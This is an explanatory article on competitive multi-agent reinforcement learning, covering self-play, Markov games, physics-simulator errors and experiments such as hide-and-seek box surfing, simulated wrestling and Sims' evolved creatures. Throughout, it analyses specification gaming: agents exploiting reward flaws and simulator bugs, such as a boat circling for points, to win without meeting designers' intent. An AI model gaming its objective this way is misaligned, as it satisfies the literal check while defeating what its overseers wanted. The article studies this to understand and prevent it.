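# Competing AI agents that exploit flaws in simulated worlds, and what this shows about intelligence and safety

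## How agents are trained against each other in simulated worlds

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. When their goals conflict, each agent's progress makes the task harder for the others, and over millions of games the agents can develop strategies that nobody programmed. Most of this work uses simulated physics, because a computer can run matches far faster and more cheaply than robots can play them. The simulations are imperfect, and some strategies work only because of the flaws. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a hide-and-seek game in which agents climbed onto boxes and rode them across the floor, which the researchers had not expected.

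### One match between two learners

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes a wrestling game between two simulated bodies in a round ring. A body wins by knocking the other to the ground or pushing it out of the ring. In one version the wrestlers are humanoids with 17 motorised joints, and in another they are four-legged "ants" with eight joints.

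Each wrestler is an *agent*, a program that observes a world and chooses actions in it. At every time step, the agent receives a list of numbers describing the angles and speeds of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, the opponent's relative position and joint angles, how far both stand from the edge of the ring, and the time left. It returns another list of numbers, which drive its joints. The learned rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's *policy*. The policy is a neural network, essentially a very large formula with adjustable parameters. The network produces an average and a spread for each joint, and the program draws the actual movement at random from that range, which is how the agent comes to make movements it has never made before.

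One complete match, from start to reset, is an *episode*. When it ends, the software gives each agent a number, the *reward*: +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser, and −1000 for both after a draw. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. Bansal and colleagues used a common reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. In each round of training, it collects a batch of play (409,600 samples here), estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than the agent's average result from that point, and adjusts the parameters to make the better actions more probable. To keep each adjustment small, the algorithm gives no credit for moving an action's probability by more than a fifth in the favoured direction.

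None of this tells the agent how to wrestle, which causes trouble at the start. An untrained humanoid cannot even stand, so it almost never wins by accident and has nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a small reward $s_t$ at every time step $t$, for standing up and staying near the centre of the ring, and then withdrew it. The agent received

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{I}[t=T]\,R$$

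where $R$ is the result of the match, $\mathbb{I}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the final step $T$ and 0 before it, and the weight $\alpha_t$ falls steadily to zero. The extra reward lasted for only about 10 to 15 percent of training. From then on, only the result counted.

### The Markov game

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes a single learner. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) pointed out that this theory can treat other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, which rules out an opponent who also learns. He took from game theory a model that allows several learners. Game theorists call it a stochastic game, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Problems* traces it to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. Littman writes in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he too was thinking about sumo,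 in his case a video game designed by his mentor David Ackley.

A Markov game for $N$ agents consists of

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, where a state is a full description of the world at one moment (for the wrestlers, the position and velocity of every body part);
- for each agent $i$, a set of observations $\mathcal{O}^i$, the part of the state that reaches that agent;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$;
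- a transition function $\mathcal{T}$, which takes the present state and the actions of all the agents and gives the probabilities of the next state;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $r^i$, which assigns a number to a state and that agent's action in it.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and actions alone, and not on how the world got there. Agent $i$ acts by a policy $\pi_{\theta^i}$, where $\theta^i$ stands for the adjustable parameters of its network, and training changes $\theta^i$ so as to raise the expected value of the *discounted return*

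$$R^i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r^i_t.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bansal and colleagues set it to 0.995, so the 1000-point reward for a win or penalty for a defeat counts for only about 367 points if it is 200 steps away. An agent therefore scores higher by winning early or, if it can't win, by delaying its defeat.

The transition function is the important entry in the list because it takes every agent's actions as input. What the first wrestler's policy earns therefore depends on the second wrestler's policy, so a policy can be called best only against a specified opponent. If the second wrestler's policy stays fixed, the first faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a stable answer, but if the second also learns, the first wrestler's best policy changes. *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*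 (Graepel, 2020) describes the other agents' changing behaviour as a changing environment that continually produces new tasks for each learner.

A game is *zero-sum* when one side gains exactly what the other loses, so that with two players $r^1 + r^2 = 0$ at every step. Neither side can then gain by helping the other, and each can increase its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the other's policy. Many games in this literature are only approximately zero-sum. In the wrestling game, both agents lose 1000 points for a draw, which discourages stalling. In hide-and-seek, the two teams receive opposite rewards of +1 and −1, but an agent that strays too far from the play area loses 10 points and no other agent gains them.

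### Self-play, co-evolution and the autocurriculum

An agent learns little from opponents that are much stronger or weaker than it is. In *self-play*, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, or against opponents that learn alongside it. This removes the need to find suitable opponents, because the opponents improve at roughly the agent's own pace. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the 1990s, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo later did too.

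*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which one agent's policy is frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. A well-known weakness of this routine is that an agent can specialise against its latest opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. Bansal and colleagues found that when each agent met only the newest version of its rival, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training was steadier when they drew opponents at random from older versions. Later methods choose old opponents more selectively, favouring those that are still hard for the agent to beat.

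*Co-evolution* is the same idea with evolutionary search in place of reinforcement learning. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate programs, scores them, discards the worst and copies the best with small random changes. It needs only a total score for each candidate, not a score for each action. In co-evolution, the score comes from contests with other candidates, so candidates face stronger opponents as the population improves. The approach is older than most of the work above. Karl Sims used it in 1994 to evolve both the bodies and the behaviour of creatures in a simulated three-dimensional world.

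Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, hold that many of the same principles govern learning and evolution. They also supplied the term *autocurriculum* for what competition produces, a sequence of ever new tasks that learning agents create for one another by adapting to each other. The opponents unintentionally take the place of a teacher who would decide what comes next.

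To show how competition creates more to learn, Leibo and colleagues start with a one-player game. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who answers each black stone with a white one, turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The second player adds vastly more to learn with hardly any new rules. Leibo and colleagues think this matters for research in practice because engineers would otherwise have to keep inventing new environments by hand, a bottleneck the researchers call the "problem problem".

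Competition does not guarantee an endless supply of new challenges, however. In rock-paper-scissors each strategy loses to another, so a population of learners can cycle through the same three challenges forever, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. Five years later, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) judged that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", meaning that they do not keep building new inventions on old ones.

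### What the simulator computes

The rules of Go define the game completely, and a program can implement them exactly. A wrestling match also needs bodies with weight, momentum and friction, so the researchers use a *physics simulator*, software that computes motion and contact in small time steps. Both the wrestling game and hide-and-seek run on a simulator named MuJoCo.

At each step MuJoCo works out where every body is, lists the pairs of shapes that touch, adds up the forces, and moves everything forward by a short interval $h$. Its developers set out the mathematics in MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the software's documentation. The central equation is a general form of Newton's second law:

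$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $M$ describes how the mass is distributed, $\dot{v}$ is the acceleration, $c$ covers gravity and the effects of rotation, $\tau$ holds the forces from motors and springs, and $f$ holds the forces from contacts, joint limits and other constraints, which $J^T$ translates into forces on the joints. The simulator has to find $f$ by solving an optimisation problem, and the developers call this the hard part. Once it has the acceleration $a_t$, it updates the velocity $v$ and then the position $q$. The simplest rule in use is

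$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}.$$

This rule treats smooth motion as a series of straight segments. A ball dropped from rest falls 4.905 metres in one second, but with steps of a hundredth of a second the rule gives about 4.954 metres, which is five centimetres too far. Halving the step halves the error but doubles the computing time. If the step is too long, the simulation can become unstable. Fast objects can also pass through obstacles undetected. A body moving at 10 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so a simulator that checks for contacts only once per step can miss anything in that gap.

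Contacts are also approximate because MuJoCo lets solid objects overlap slightly. The software measures the distance between two surfaces, which becomes negative when they overlap, and applies a force that pushes them apart. Users can make a contact nearly hard, but not perfectly hard. The developers have good reasons for this choice. Real materials also deform under pressure, and no fast general method exists for solving the exact equations for hard contact with friction. They regard both hard and soft models as "different approximations to physical reality". *Rigid constraint model*, part of the documentation for Genesis World, another current simulator, describes the same trade-off of allowing small constraint violations to gain stability at large time steps.

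Simulated bodies can also gain energy that has no physical source. MuJoCo's developers warn that this can happen when fast-spinning bodies are simulated too simply, and they have built in a correction for free-floating ones. Damping should slow things down, but with unsuitable coefficients it can add energy instead, and the software does not check for this.

An engineer testing a robot design can tolerate errors of this size, but a learning agent may exploit them, because training reinforces any movement that earns reward, even if it does so through a numerical error. MuJoCo is also deterministic. The same state and actions give the same result on the same machine and version, so a trick that worked once will work again from the same starting point. Researchers often counter this with *randomisation*, varying the layout, objects or physics between episodes so that a policy cannot rely on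 one version of the world. This helps against tricks that need one exact arrangement, but much less against errors that are present in every version.

### A flaw in the objective and a flaw in the world

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that appears in training although neither the reward nor the program directly specifies it. In one run of the wrestling game, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring, although neither move was part of the reward. Both are welcome behaviours, recognisable as tactics from real wrestling.

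*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress round it, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, hitting them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

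The water, collisions and targets in the boat's world all worked as the game's makers had built them. The mistake was in the objective, because the researchers wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets. In another case, from a collection assembled by Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the simulator, so the flaw there is in the world rather than the objective. An *environment exploit* is a strategy that works only because the simulated world permits something its designer did not intend. Riding on boxes in hide-and-seek is one, because the agents could push themselves along even when they were off the floor.

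A flawed objective can usually be told from a flawed world by asking whether the behaviour would still earn reward in a faithful copy of the real world. A real boat could circle a real lagoon all day if each target earned a reward, but a real robot with its legs hooked together would stay where it was. Designers can fix a flawed objective by changing the reward, but a flawed world requires a repair to the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues call both problems specification gaming, because the choice of training environment is part of how a designer specifies a task. That is reasonable, but the distinction matters for competing agents. It is much easier to state who won a match than what good driving looks like, so a competitive game leaves less room for error in the objective, though it still leaves some. When Bansal and colleagues kept the extra reward for standing near the centre of the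 ring throughout training, their wrestlers learned to move to the centre and stand there. When the reward depends only on winning, the remaining mistakes are mostly in the simulated world.

Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and it is not obvious where winning by exploiting a simulator belongs. Such an exploit may be a sign of capability, because the agent found a way to win that its designers had overlooked. It may also be a sign of danger, because the agent satisfied the rules as implemented but not as intended.

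## Theory: why competition produces new strategies and finds flaws

Bansal and colleagues made two claims about competition when they presented their wrestlers. They argued that opponents add complexity that the world lacks, so agents in a bare ring with a simple rule can develop behaviour far more complex than the ring or the rule. They also called self-play a "perfect curriculum" because an opponent of equal strength always provides the right level of difficulty. Both claims have good support, though the second is too strong as stated. The same competitive process also leads agents to flaws in the simulator.

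### Complexity from opponents

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) give the first claim a mathematical form in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. Let $n$ be the number of bits of information each player can pass to the other through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then, for any pattern of wins and losses among about $2^n$ strategies, the game contains a set of strategies whose results against each other match that pattern.

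The proof builds such strategies by numbering them and drawing up any table of which should beat which. Each strategy uses its opening moves to encode its own number and reads its opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result in the table, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. Moves in noughts and crosses can carry 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies. Moves in Go can carry at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last.

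The rules of Go are short, so nearly all of this structure comes from the ways players can interact. But the proof uses contrived, weak strategies that nobody trying to win would choose. The theorem shows how much complexity a simple game allows, but not that learning agents will discover clever strategies.

### What an equal opponent provides

The second claim follows from the Elo model, which chess federations use to rate players. Each agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and its chance of beating agent $w$ is

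$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (f(v)-f(w))}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A small improvement in the agent's rating raises its chance of winning at the rate $\alpha P(1-P)$. That rate is highest in an even match, at $0.25\alpha$. For an agent that already wins 99 percent of its matches, or only 1 percent, it is $0.0099\alpha$, about 25 times lower, so the results barely show whether a change in play was an improvement. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the success of self-play in chess and Go along these lines, since the opponent's rating rises with the agent's own.

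Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested the idea with a deliberately crude method. A neural network judged backgammon positions using 3,980 adjustable numbers, all initially zero. In each generation, the program made a slightly altered copy of the network and let the two play. If the copy won clearly enough, the program moved the original's numbers 5 percent of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40 percent of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program.

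They then trained new networks against fixed opponents taken from the first run. Learning started fast against a weak opponent and slowed once the learner was winning most games. It started slowly against a strong opponent, then sped up as the learner's chance of winning rose towards 50%. Self-play worked better than training against any fixed opponent, because it kept the learner's chance of winning near 50% throughout.

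But equally matched agents don't always learn from each other. Two untrained humanoids, for example, learn nothing from each other without the starting reward. Backgammon is easier for beginners to learn through self-play because it has no draws, a game between two random players eventually ends, and a weak player can still win with lucky dice until late in the game. Pollack and Blair conclude that much of self-play's success in backgammon came from the game itself.

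### Why training finds flaws

The learning algorithms in this field adjust a policy along the *policy gradient*,

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the network's parameters that makes the action $a_t$ more likely in the state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the action did than the agent's average result. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over matches in the simulator, so the policy depends on the transition function in the code, including any errors, rather than the one the designer had in mind.

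This is equally true of an agent that trains alone, but competition adds to the pressure. When only the result counts, a minor error in the physics becomes valuable as soon as it decides a match. The pressure is greatest on the side that is losing. Suppose a win is worth $+1$, a loss $-1$, and an agent wins a fraction $w$ of its matches, so that its average result is $2w-1$. A trick that always wins then has an advantage of

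$$1-(2w-1) = 2(1-w).$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, a strategy that always wins would raise an agent's average score by 0.1 if the agent already wins 95 percent of the time, and by 1.9 if it wins only 5 percent. So when an opponent has blocked the ordinary ways of winning, an agent gains far more from finding any way that remains, including a bug. In hide-and-seek, the seekers began to ride on boxes after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. Opponents that keep changing also force each other into positions and collisions that the developers never tried.

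An agent can profit from a flaw in its opponent just as it can from a flaw in the simulator. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that an algorithm set to beat a given group of agents may return a strategy that beats them but is otherwise very weak. They cite the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Further training can remove a weakness in an opponent's policy, but it cannot fix a flaw in the simulator. The opponent can only look for behaviour that makes that flaw useless, and such behaviour may not exist.

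### Illustration: a one-in-100-million accident

Training can reinforce the use of a flaw only after an agent has stumbled on it. Suppose that an accident has a chance of $p = 10^{-8}$ in each episode. The chance that it never happens in $N$ episodes is $(1-p)^N$, which is very nearly $e^{-pN}$. Baker and colleagues saw box surfing after 380 million episodes. Over that many episodes $pN = 3.8$, and the chance that the accident happens at least once is

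$$1-e^{-3.8} \approx 0.98.$$

A developer who watched 10,000 episodes would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the same accident.

An accident has to recur often for the agent to learn it, because a single success in a huge batch of play changes the policy only slightly, and later training may undo the change. Suppose each success makes the accident a fifth more likely and nothing reverses the gain. If the first success takes 100 million episodes on average, the next takes 83 million and the one after that 69 million, and the waits add up to about 600 million before the trick becomes routine. If the trick consists of ten actions and each becomes a fifth more likely, every success makes the whole sequence about six times more likely, and the total falls to about 120 million. In both cases the early waits take up most of the time, so a strategy can seem to appear suddenly after a long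 period in which nothing happened.

The numbers are invented, and real chances change as the agents learn. A seeker that has never learned to climb a ramp will hardly ever end up on top of a box. The hiders' shelters gave seekers a reason to learn to use ramps, which made them much more likely to get on top of a box by accident later.

### Illustration: a glitch in rock-paper-scissors

Once an agent discovers a flaw, what happens next depends on whether the flaw has a counter. Suppose we score rock-paper-scissors as $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, and add a glitch move G that beats all three ordinary moves. Play should settle at the *Nash equilibrium*. In a zero-sum game like this one, where both players have the same options, this is a mix of moves that no single move beats on average.

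If a player uses G with probability $q$, an opponent who always plays G earns $1-q$ on average, which is more than zero unless $q = 1$. The only equilibrium is for both players to play G every time, so they use the same bug and every game is a draw.

Now add a move L that beats G and loses to the other three. The table gives the result for the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | G | L |
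|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| G | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| L | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Let $r, p, s, g, l$ be the probabilities of the five moves. A mix always breaks even against itself. If no move earns more than zero against it, then no move that it uses can earn less than zero either. With all five in use, this gives

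$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Rock:}\quad & s - p - g + l = 0\\
\text{Paper:}\quad & r - s - g + l = 0\\
\text{Scissors:}\quad & p - r - g + l = 0\\
\text{G:}\quad & r + p + s - l = 0\\
\text{L:}\quad & g - (r + p + s) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the first three lines gives $3(l-g)=0$, so $l = g$. The same three lines then give $r = p = s$, and the last two lines give $g = l = 3r$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $9r = 1$. Rock, paper and scissors each have probability 1/9, and G and L each have 1/3. Rock, paper and scissors together now act as one move in a larger rock-paper-scissors, where they beat L, L beats G, and G beats them.

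Balduzzi and colleagues' *effective diversity* measures this change. For payoffs like these, it is the chance that one player drawn from the equilibrium beats another. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors scores 1/3. Adding G alone lowers the score to 0, while adding both G and L raises it to 10/27, or about 0.37. A glitch therefore destroys variety unless it has a counter, in which case it adds some. Even with both G and L, the strategies the designer intended make up only a third of play.

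The equilibrium also depends on how L does against the other moves. If L drew with rock, paper and scissors instead of losing to them, G would drop out of the equilibrium, but players would have to use L at least half the time to keep it out. Balduzzi and colleagues also mention a move that always forces a tie. Adding it makes an equilibrium trivial to find but leaves all the game's other strategies and counter-strategies for a learner to discover.

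### Games with no best strategy

An agent in self-play may not settle into an equilibrium mix. If it trains only to beat its latest opponent, it answers G with L, L with rock, and rock with G, so it repeatedly drops and rediscovers the glitch.

Such cycles arise because self-play relies on what mathematicians call *transitivity*. An agent that beats its latest opponent must also beat everyone whom that opponent could beat. Balduzzi and colleagues write $\phi(v,w)$ for the margin by which agent $v$ beats agent $w$. In a purely transitive game it is a difference between two ratings,

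$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w),$$

and any improvement against one opponent is an improvement against all. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's margins over all possible opponents average to zero, so every gain against some is a loss against others. They proved that every zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Their example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and $v$ beats $w$ by the margin $\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$. This margin is largest when both agents are on the rim and $v$ is a quarter turn clockwise from $w$. A learner that always picks the best reply to its latest opponent therefore moves a quarter turn clockwise each time. Each new agent beats the previous one by the maximum margin, but the best reply to the fourth agent is the first, so the learner ends up back where it started.

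Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for strength, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter each other, and narrow at the point of perfect play. They sampled about 1,000 agents for each game and found this shape in all nine real games they examined, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. They did not find it in *Blotto*, a game in which players divide troops between battlefields. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), however, reports that the number of cycles is strongly correlated with the strength of the strategies in the results of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, but not in games such as Hex.

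The shape explains why training against many opponents helps. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a small population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost every experiment with the real games. A purely transitive game required only a single opponent, but no population was large enough for the disc game.

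The critical size depends on how wide the top is at the skill level where training takes place. Agents that start out strong, for instance by first learning to imitate human players, need fewer opponents. But there is no simple way to find the width without working through every possible line of play, which would be enough to solve the game directly.

A strategy's height on the top measures its strength purely by results. A glitch such as G, which beats everything and has no counter, would therefore sit at the tip and count as the most skilful play the game allows.

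### The failures of co-evolution

Researchers who evolved competing programs met these problems long before the current work on reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) credits Ficici and Pollack (1998) with describing the balance that co-evolution has to keep between the collapse of one competitor and a stable state in which both stop innovating.

The collapse usually begins with *disengagement*, when one population gets so far ahead that every candidate in the other loses every contest. Selection then can't favor the better losers over the worse ones, and $P(1-P)$ in the Elo formula is close to zero. Bansal and colleagues saw one-sided runs when each agent played only against its newest rival, and these look like the same failure.

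*Cycling* is the failure seen in the disc game. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, describe a population that "chases its own tail", returning to the same strategies although each step looks like an improvement. They studied this in three simple number games, where an outside measure could show whether the strategies were really improving. They found that even without cycles of superiority, strategies with several independent dimensions can cause oscillation and failure. For example, a wrestler may need both to push and to resist a trip, but if its current opponents never try to trip it, nothing maintains the second skill.

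In a *mediocre stable state*, neither side gains by changing its play, though an outsider could beat both. Pollack and Blair report that early self-playing programs often kept to the same kinds of game and stayed vulnerable to anyone who played differently. The problem was worst in games without chance, such as chess, because they have no dice to push players into positions they would not have chosen. Agents can even settle into colluding with each other. Pollack and Blair also suggest that a little cycling may help by breaking up a small group of mediocre champions before they can block further progress.

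### Why the win rate does not measure progress

An agent that plays a copy of itself wins as often as it loses, whether it is a beginner or a master. When two different policies train against each other, one side's win rate can rise because it has improved or because the other has got worse. Pollack and Blair also tested their network against an outside benchmark, PUBEVAL. In their first run, altered copies beat the reigning network more and more often, yet after about 20,000 generations the network's results against PUBEVAL began to falter. Reward can also fall while agents improve. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered a defence against box surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to carry it out.

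Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress that a win rate does not separate. *Local* progress is improvement against current opponents, *historical* progress is improvement against earlier ones, and *global* progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Global progress can only be estimated, for example by testing agents against opponents from separate training runs.

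One study compared four methods on simulated predator and prey robots, with ten runs of each method and 75 billion steps per run. Three methods drew opponents from an archive of earlier champions. The fourth, called Generalist, tested each changed robot against opponents it had not trained with, and discarded changes that helped only against familiar ones. In the long run, all four methods produced robots that were better against opponents in general, but only Generalist improved in every phase. Its best predators scored 0.572 on average against the best prey from all the methods, where 1 means an instant capture, while the plain archive method scored 0.282. Even so, one of Generalist's champion predators could not catch a prey robot that moved back and forth, because this movement made the predator spin on the spot.

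### When self-play keeps improving

In a game with transitive ratings, an agent improves as long as it keeps beating its latest opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a more demanding condition ensures improvement in games with cycles. They sort strategies into groups by finding the equilibrium of the whole game, setting aside the strategies played in it, and repeating this with the rest. If the training population contains an entire group, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger group.

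*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes cycling and forgetting to the lack of a stable reference for judging candidates while their opponents keep changing. It proposes a control mechanism that supplies this reference and improves it during training. The held-out opponents in the Generalist method serve a similar purpose. Benford and Lehre develop a way to prove when a co-evolutionary algorithm will reliably keep an equilibrium once it has found one, but such a proof doesn't ensure that training will find it.

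None of these results shows how often each case occurs in real training. The chance of finding a flaw depends on the simulator's code and on what the agents can already do. Whether the flaw has a counter depends on the full set of possible strategies, and even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ of them. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems permanently beaten may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. If a glitch wins every match, researchers therefore can't tell from the results alone whether no counter exists or the agents haven't found it yet.

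## Experiments with competing bodies and programs

We need experiments as well as theory to learn how often competition produces general skill rather than only a counter to the latest opponent. Researchers have run such experiments with simulated bodies since the 1990s, and more recently with computer programs that attack each other in memory.

### Creatures fighting over a cube

Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, presented creatures built of jointed blocks that swam, walked, jumped or competed for a green cube. In the contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight simulated seconds to take control of it. If they finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first creature scored

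$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2-d_1}{d_1+d_2}$$

and the second scored $2-f_1$. A creature that ended up one unit from the cube, with its opponent three units away, scored 1.5 to the opponent's 0.5. It could raise its score by getting closer or by keeping the opponent away.

Each creature grew from a set of instructions for its blocks, joints and a small control network. The network received signals about joint angles, touch, and the directions of the cube and the opponent. A population usually had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and altered or combined copies of them replaced the rest. Within one population, Sims matched every creature against the winner of the previous generation, which took 299 contests per generation instead of the 44,850 needed to test every pair. In most runs, he evolved two separate populations against each other.

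The creatures found many ways to reach the cube, including rolling, crawling like an inchworm and falling forward with an arm out. Their opponents then evolved counters, such as shoving the rival away, moving the cube or covering it up. In some runs the lead switched several times, but in others one population found a good method early and the other never caught up. Sims also collected the best creatures from separate runs and had them compete. The creature that narrowly won had two arms and used one to bat the cube sideways into the other. A larger creature could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it lost to faster ones.

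This evidence is informal. The contest had no outside measure of success, so Sims chose the pairing method whose results looked most interesting to him. Most of the creatures also behaved the same way whatever their opponent did. One crab-like creature walked forward, missed the cube and carried on over its opponent. Sims suspected that populations had adapted more easily than individuals, and he suggested that creatures might need to face many different kinds of opponent before adaptive behaviour gave them an advantage.

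He also had to guard against unwanted solutions. A tall creature could win by toppling onto the cube, so he made taller creatures start further back and let every body settle under gravity before the contest began. Toppling would also work with real blocks, so this flaw was in the contest's rules. Outside the contests, some creatures exploited flaws in the simulator itself. They grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them, which would not move a real body. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and use any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error.

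### Four games for ants and humanoids

Bansal and colleagues kept the bodies fixed and trained only the policies. They used four games, including a wrestling game called Sumo. They tried Sumo and the first game described below with both the four-legged ants and the humanoids.

| Game | Aim | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the goal on the far side first | +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser, −1000 each if neither arrives |
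| You Shall Not Pass | One agent runs for the goal and the other blocks it | Runner: +1000 or −1000. Blocker: +1000 for a successful block if still standing, 0 if not, −1000 if the runner gets through |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser, −1000 each for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | One agent kicks a ball at a goal and the other defends it | +1000 for the winner and −1000 for the loser, with extra rewards for the defender |

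In Run to Goal, ants learned to block each other, brace themselves and topple the opponent with their legs. The humanoids mostly ran and avoided each other, but tried to regain their balance when they collided. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. Some Sumo humanoids took a stable stance and hit their opponents with their heads. The kickers learned to kick the ball high and to move quickly left and right near it before kicking, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as an attempt to fool the defender.

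None of the rewards were specifically for ducking or feinting, so these are good examples of emergent behaviour. It is less clear how typical they are, because different random starting points often led to different behaviour. The evidence for most of these tactics is a description and a highlights video, with no count of how many runs produced each one.

#### What the starting reward did

The starting reward for basic movement faded to zero over 500 rounds of training (about 205 million samples), or over 1,000 rounds in Kick and Defend. The reward varied by game. A Sumo humanoid received 5 points per step while its body was high enough off the ground and lost 5 when it was not. It lost further points for effort, hard impacts and distance from the centre of the ring. A kicker was also penalised for its distance from the ball and for the ball's distance from the goal, so early in training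 the designers were in effect teaching it to approach the ball and move it towards the goal.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the starting reward throughout, to find out how much of the final behaviour it explained. In sets of 800 games between the two kinds, the agents whose starting reward had faded won by a clear margin.

The size of the rewards helps to explain why. A humanoid that stayed on its feet for 200 steps earned 1,000 points before deductions, as much as for winning, and a win would have ended the match and its chance to earn more points. This is consistent with the wrestlers standing in the centre of the ring. In Kick and Defend, the defender learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. A defender trained with the fading reward stopped this easily. The agents needed the starting reward to begin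 learning, but they developed more effective tactics through competition.

#### Old opponents and changing worlds

Training against older versions of its opponents stops an agent from forgetting how to beat earlier tactics. To test how old those versions should be, Bansal and colleagues trained four Sumo agents for each body, each with opponents drawn from a different part of the training history, and then played the four against each other. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining matches were draws.

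| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half of versions | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best alternative differed between the two bodies. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps. This explanation seems plausible, but each setting had only one agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

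When the ball in Kick and Defend always started in the same place, the kicker learned to kick it only from there. The kicker did not learn to kick at all when the starting positions of the ball and the agents varied widely from the beginning of training. It learned to handle varied positions only when the researchers began with a little randomisation and gradually increased it.

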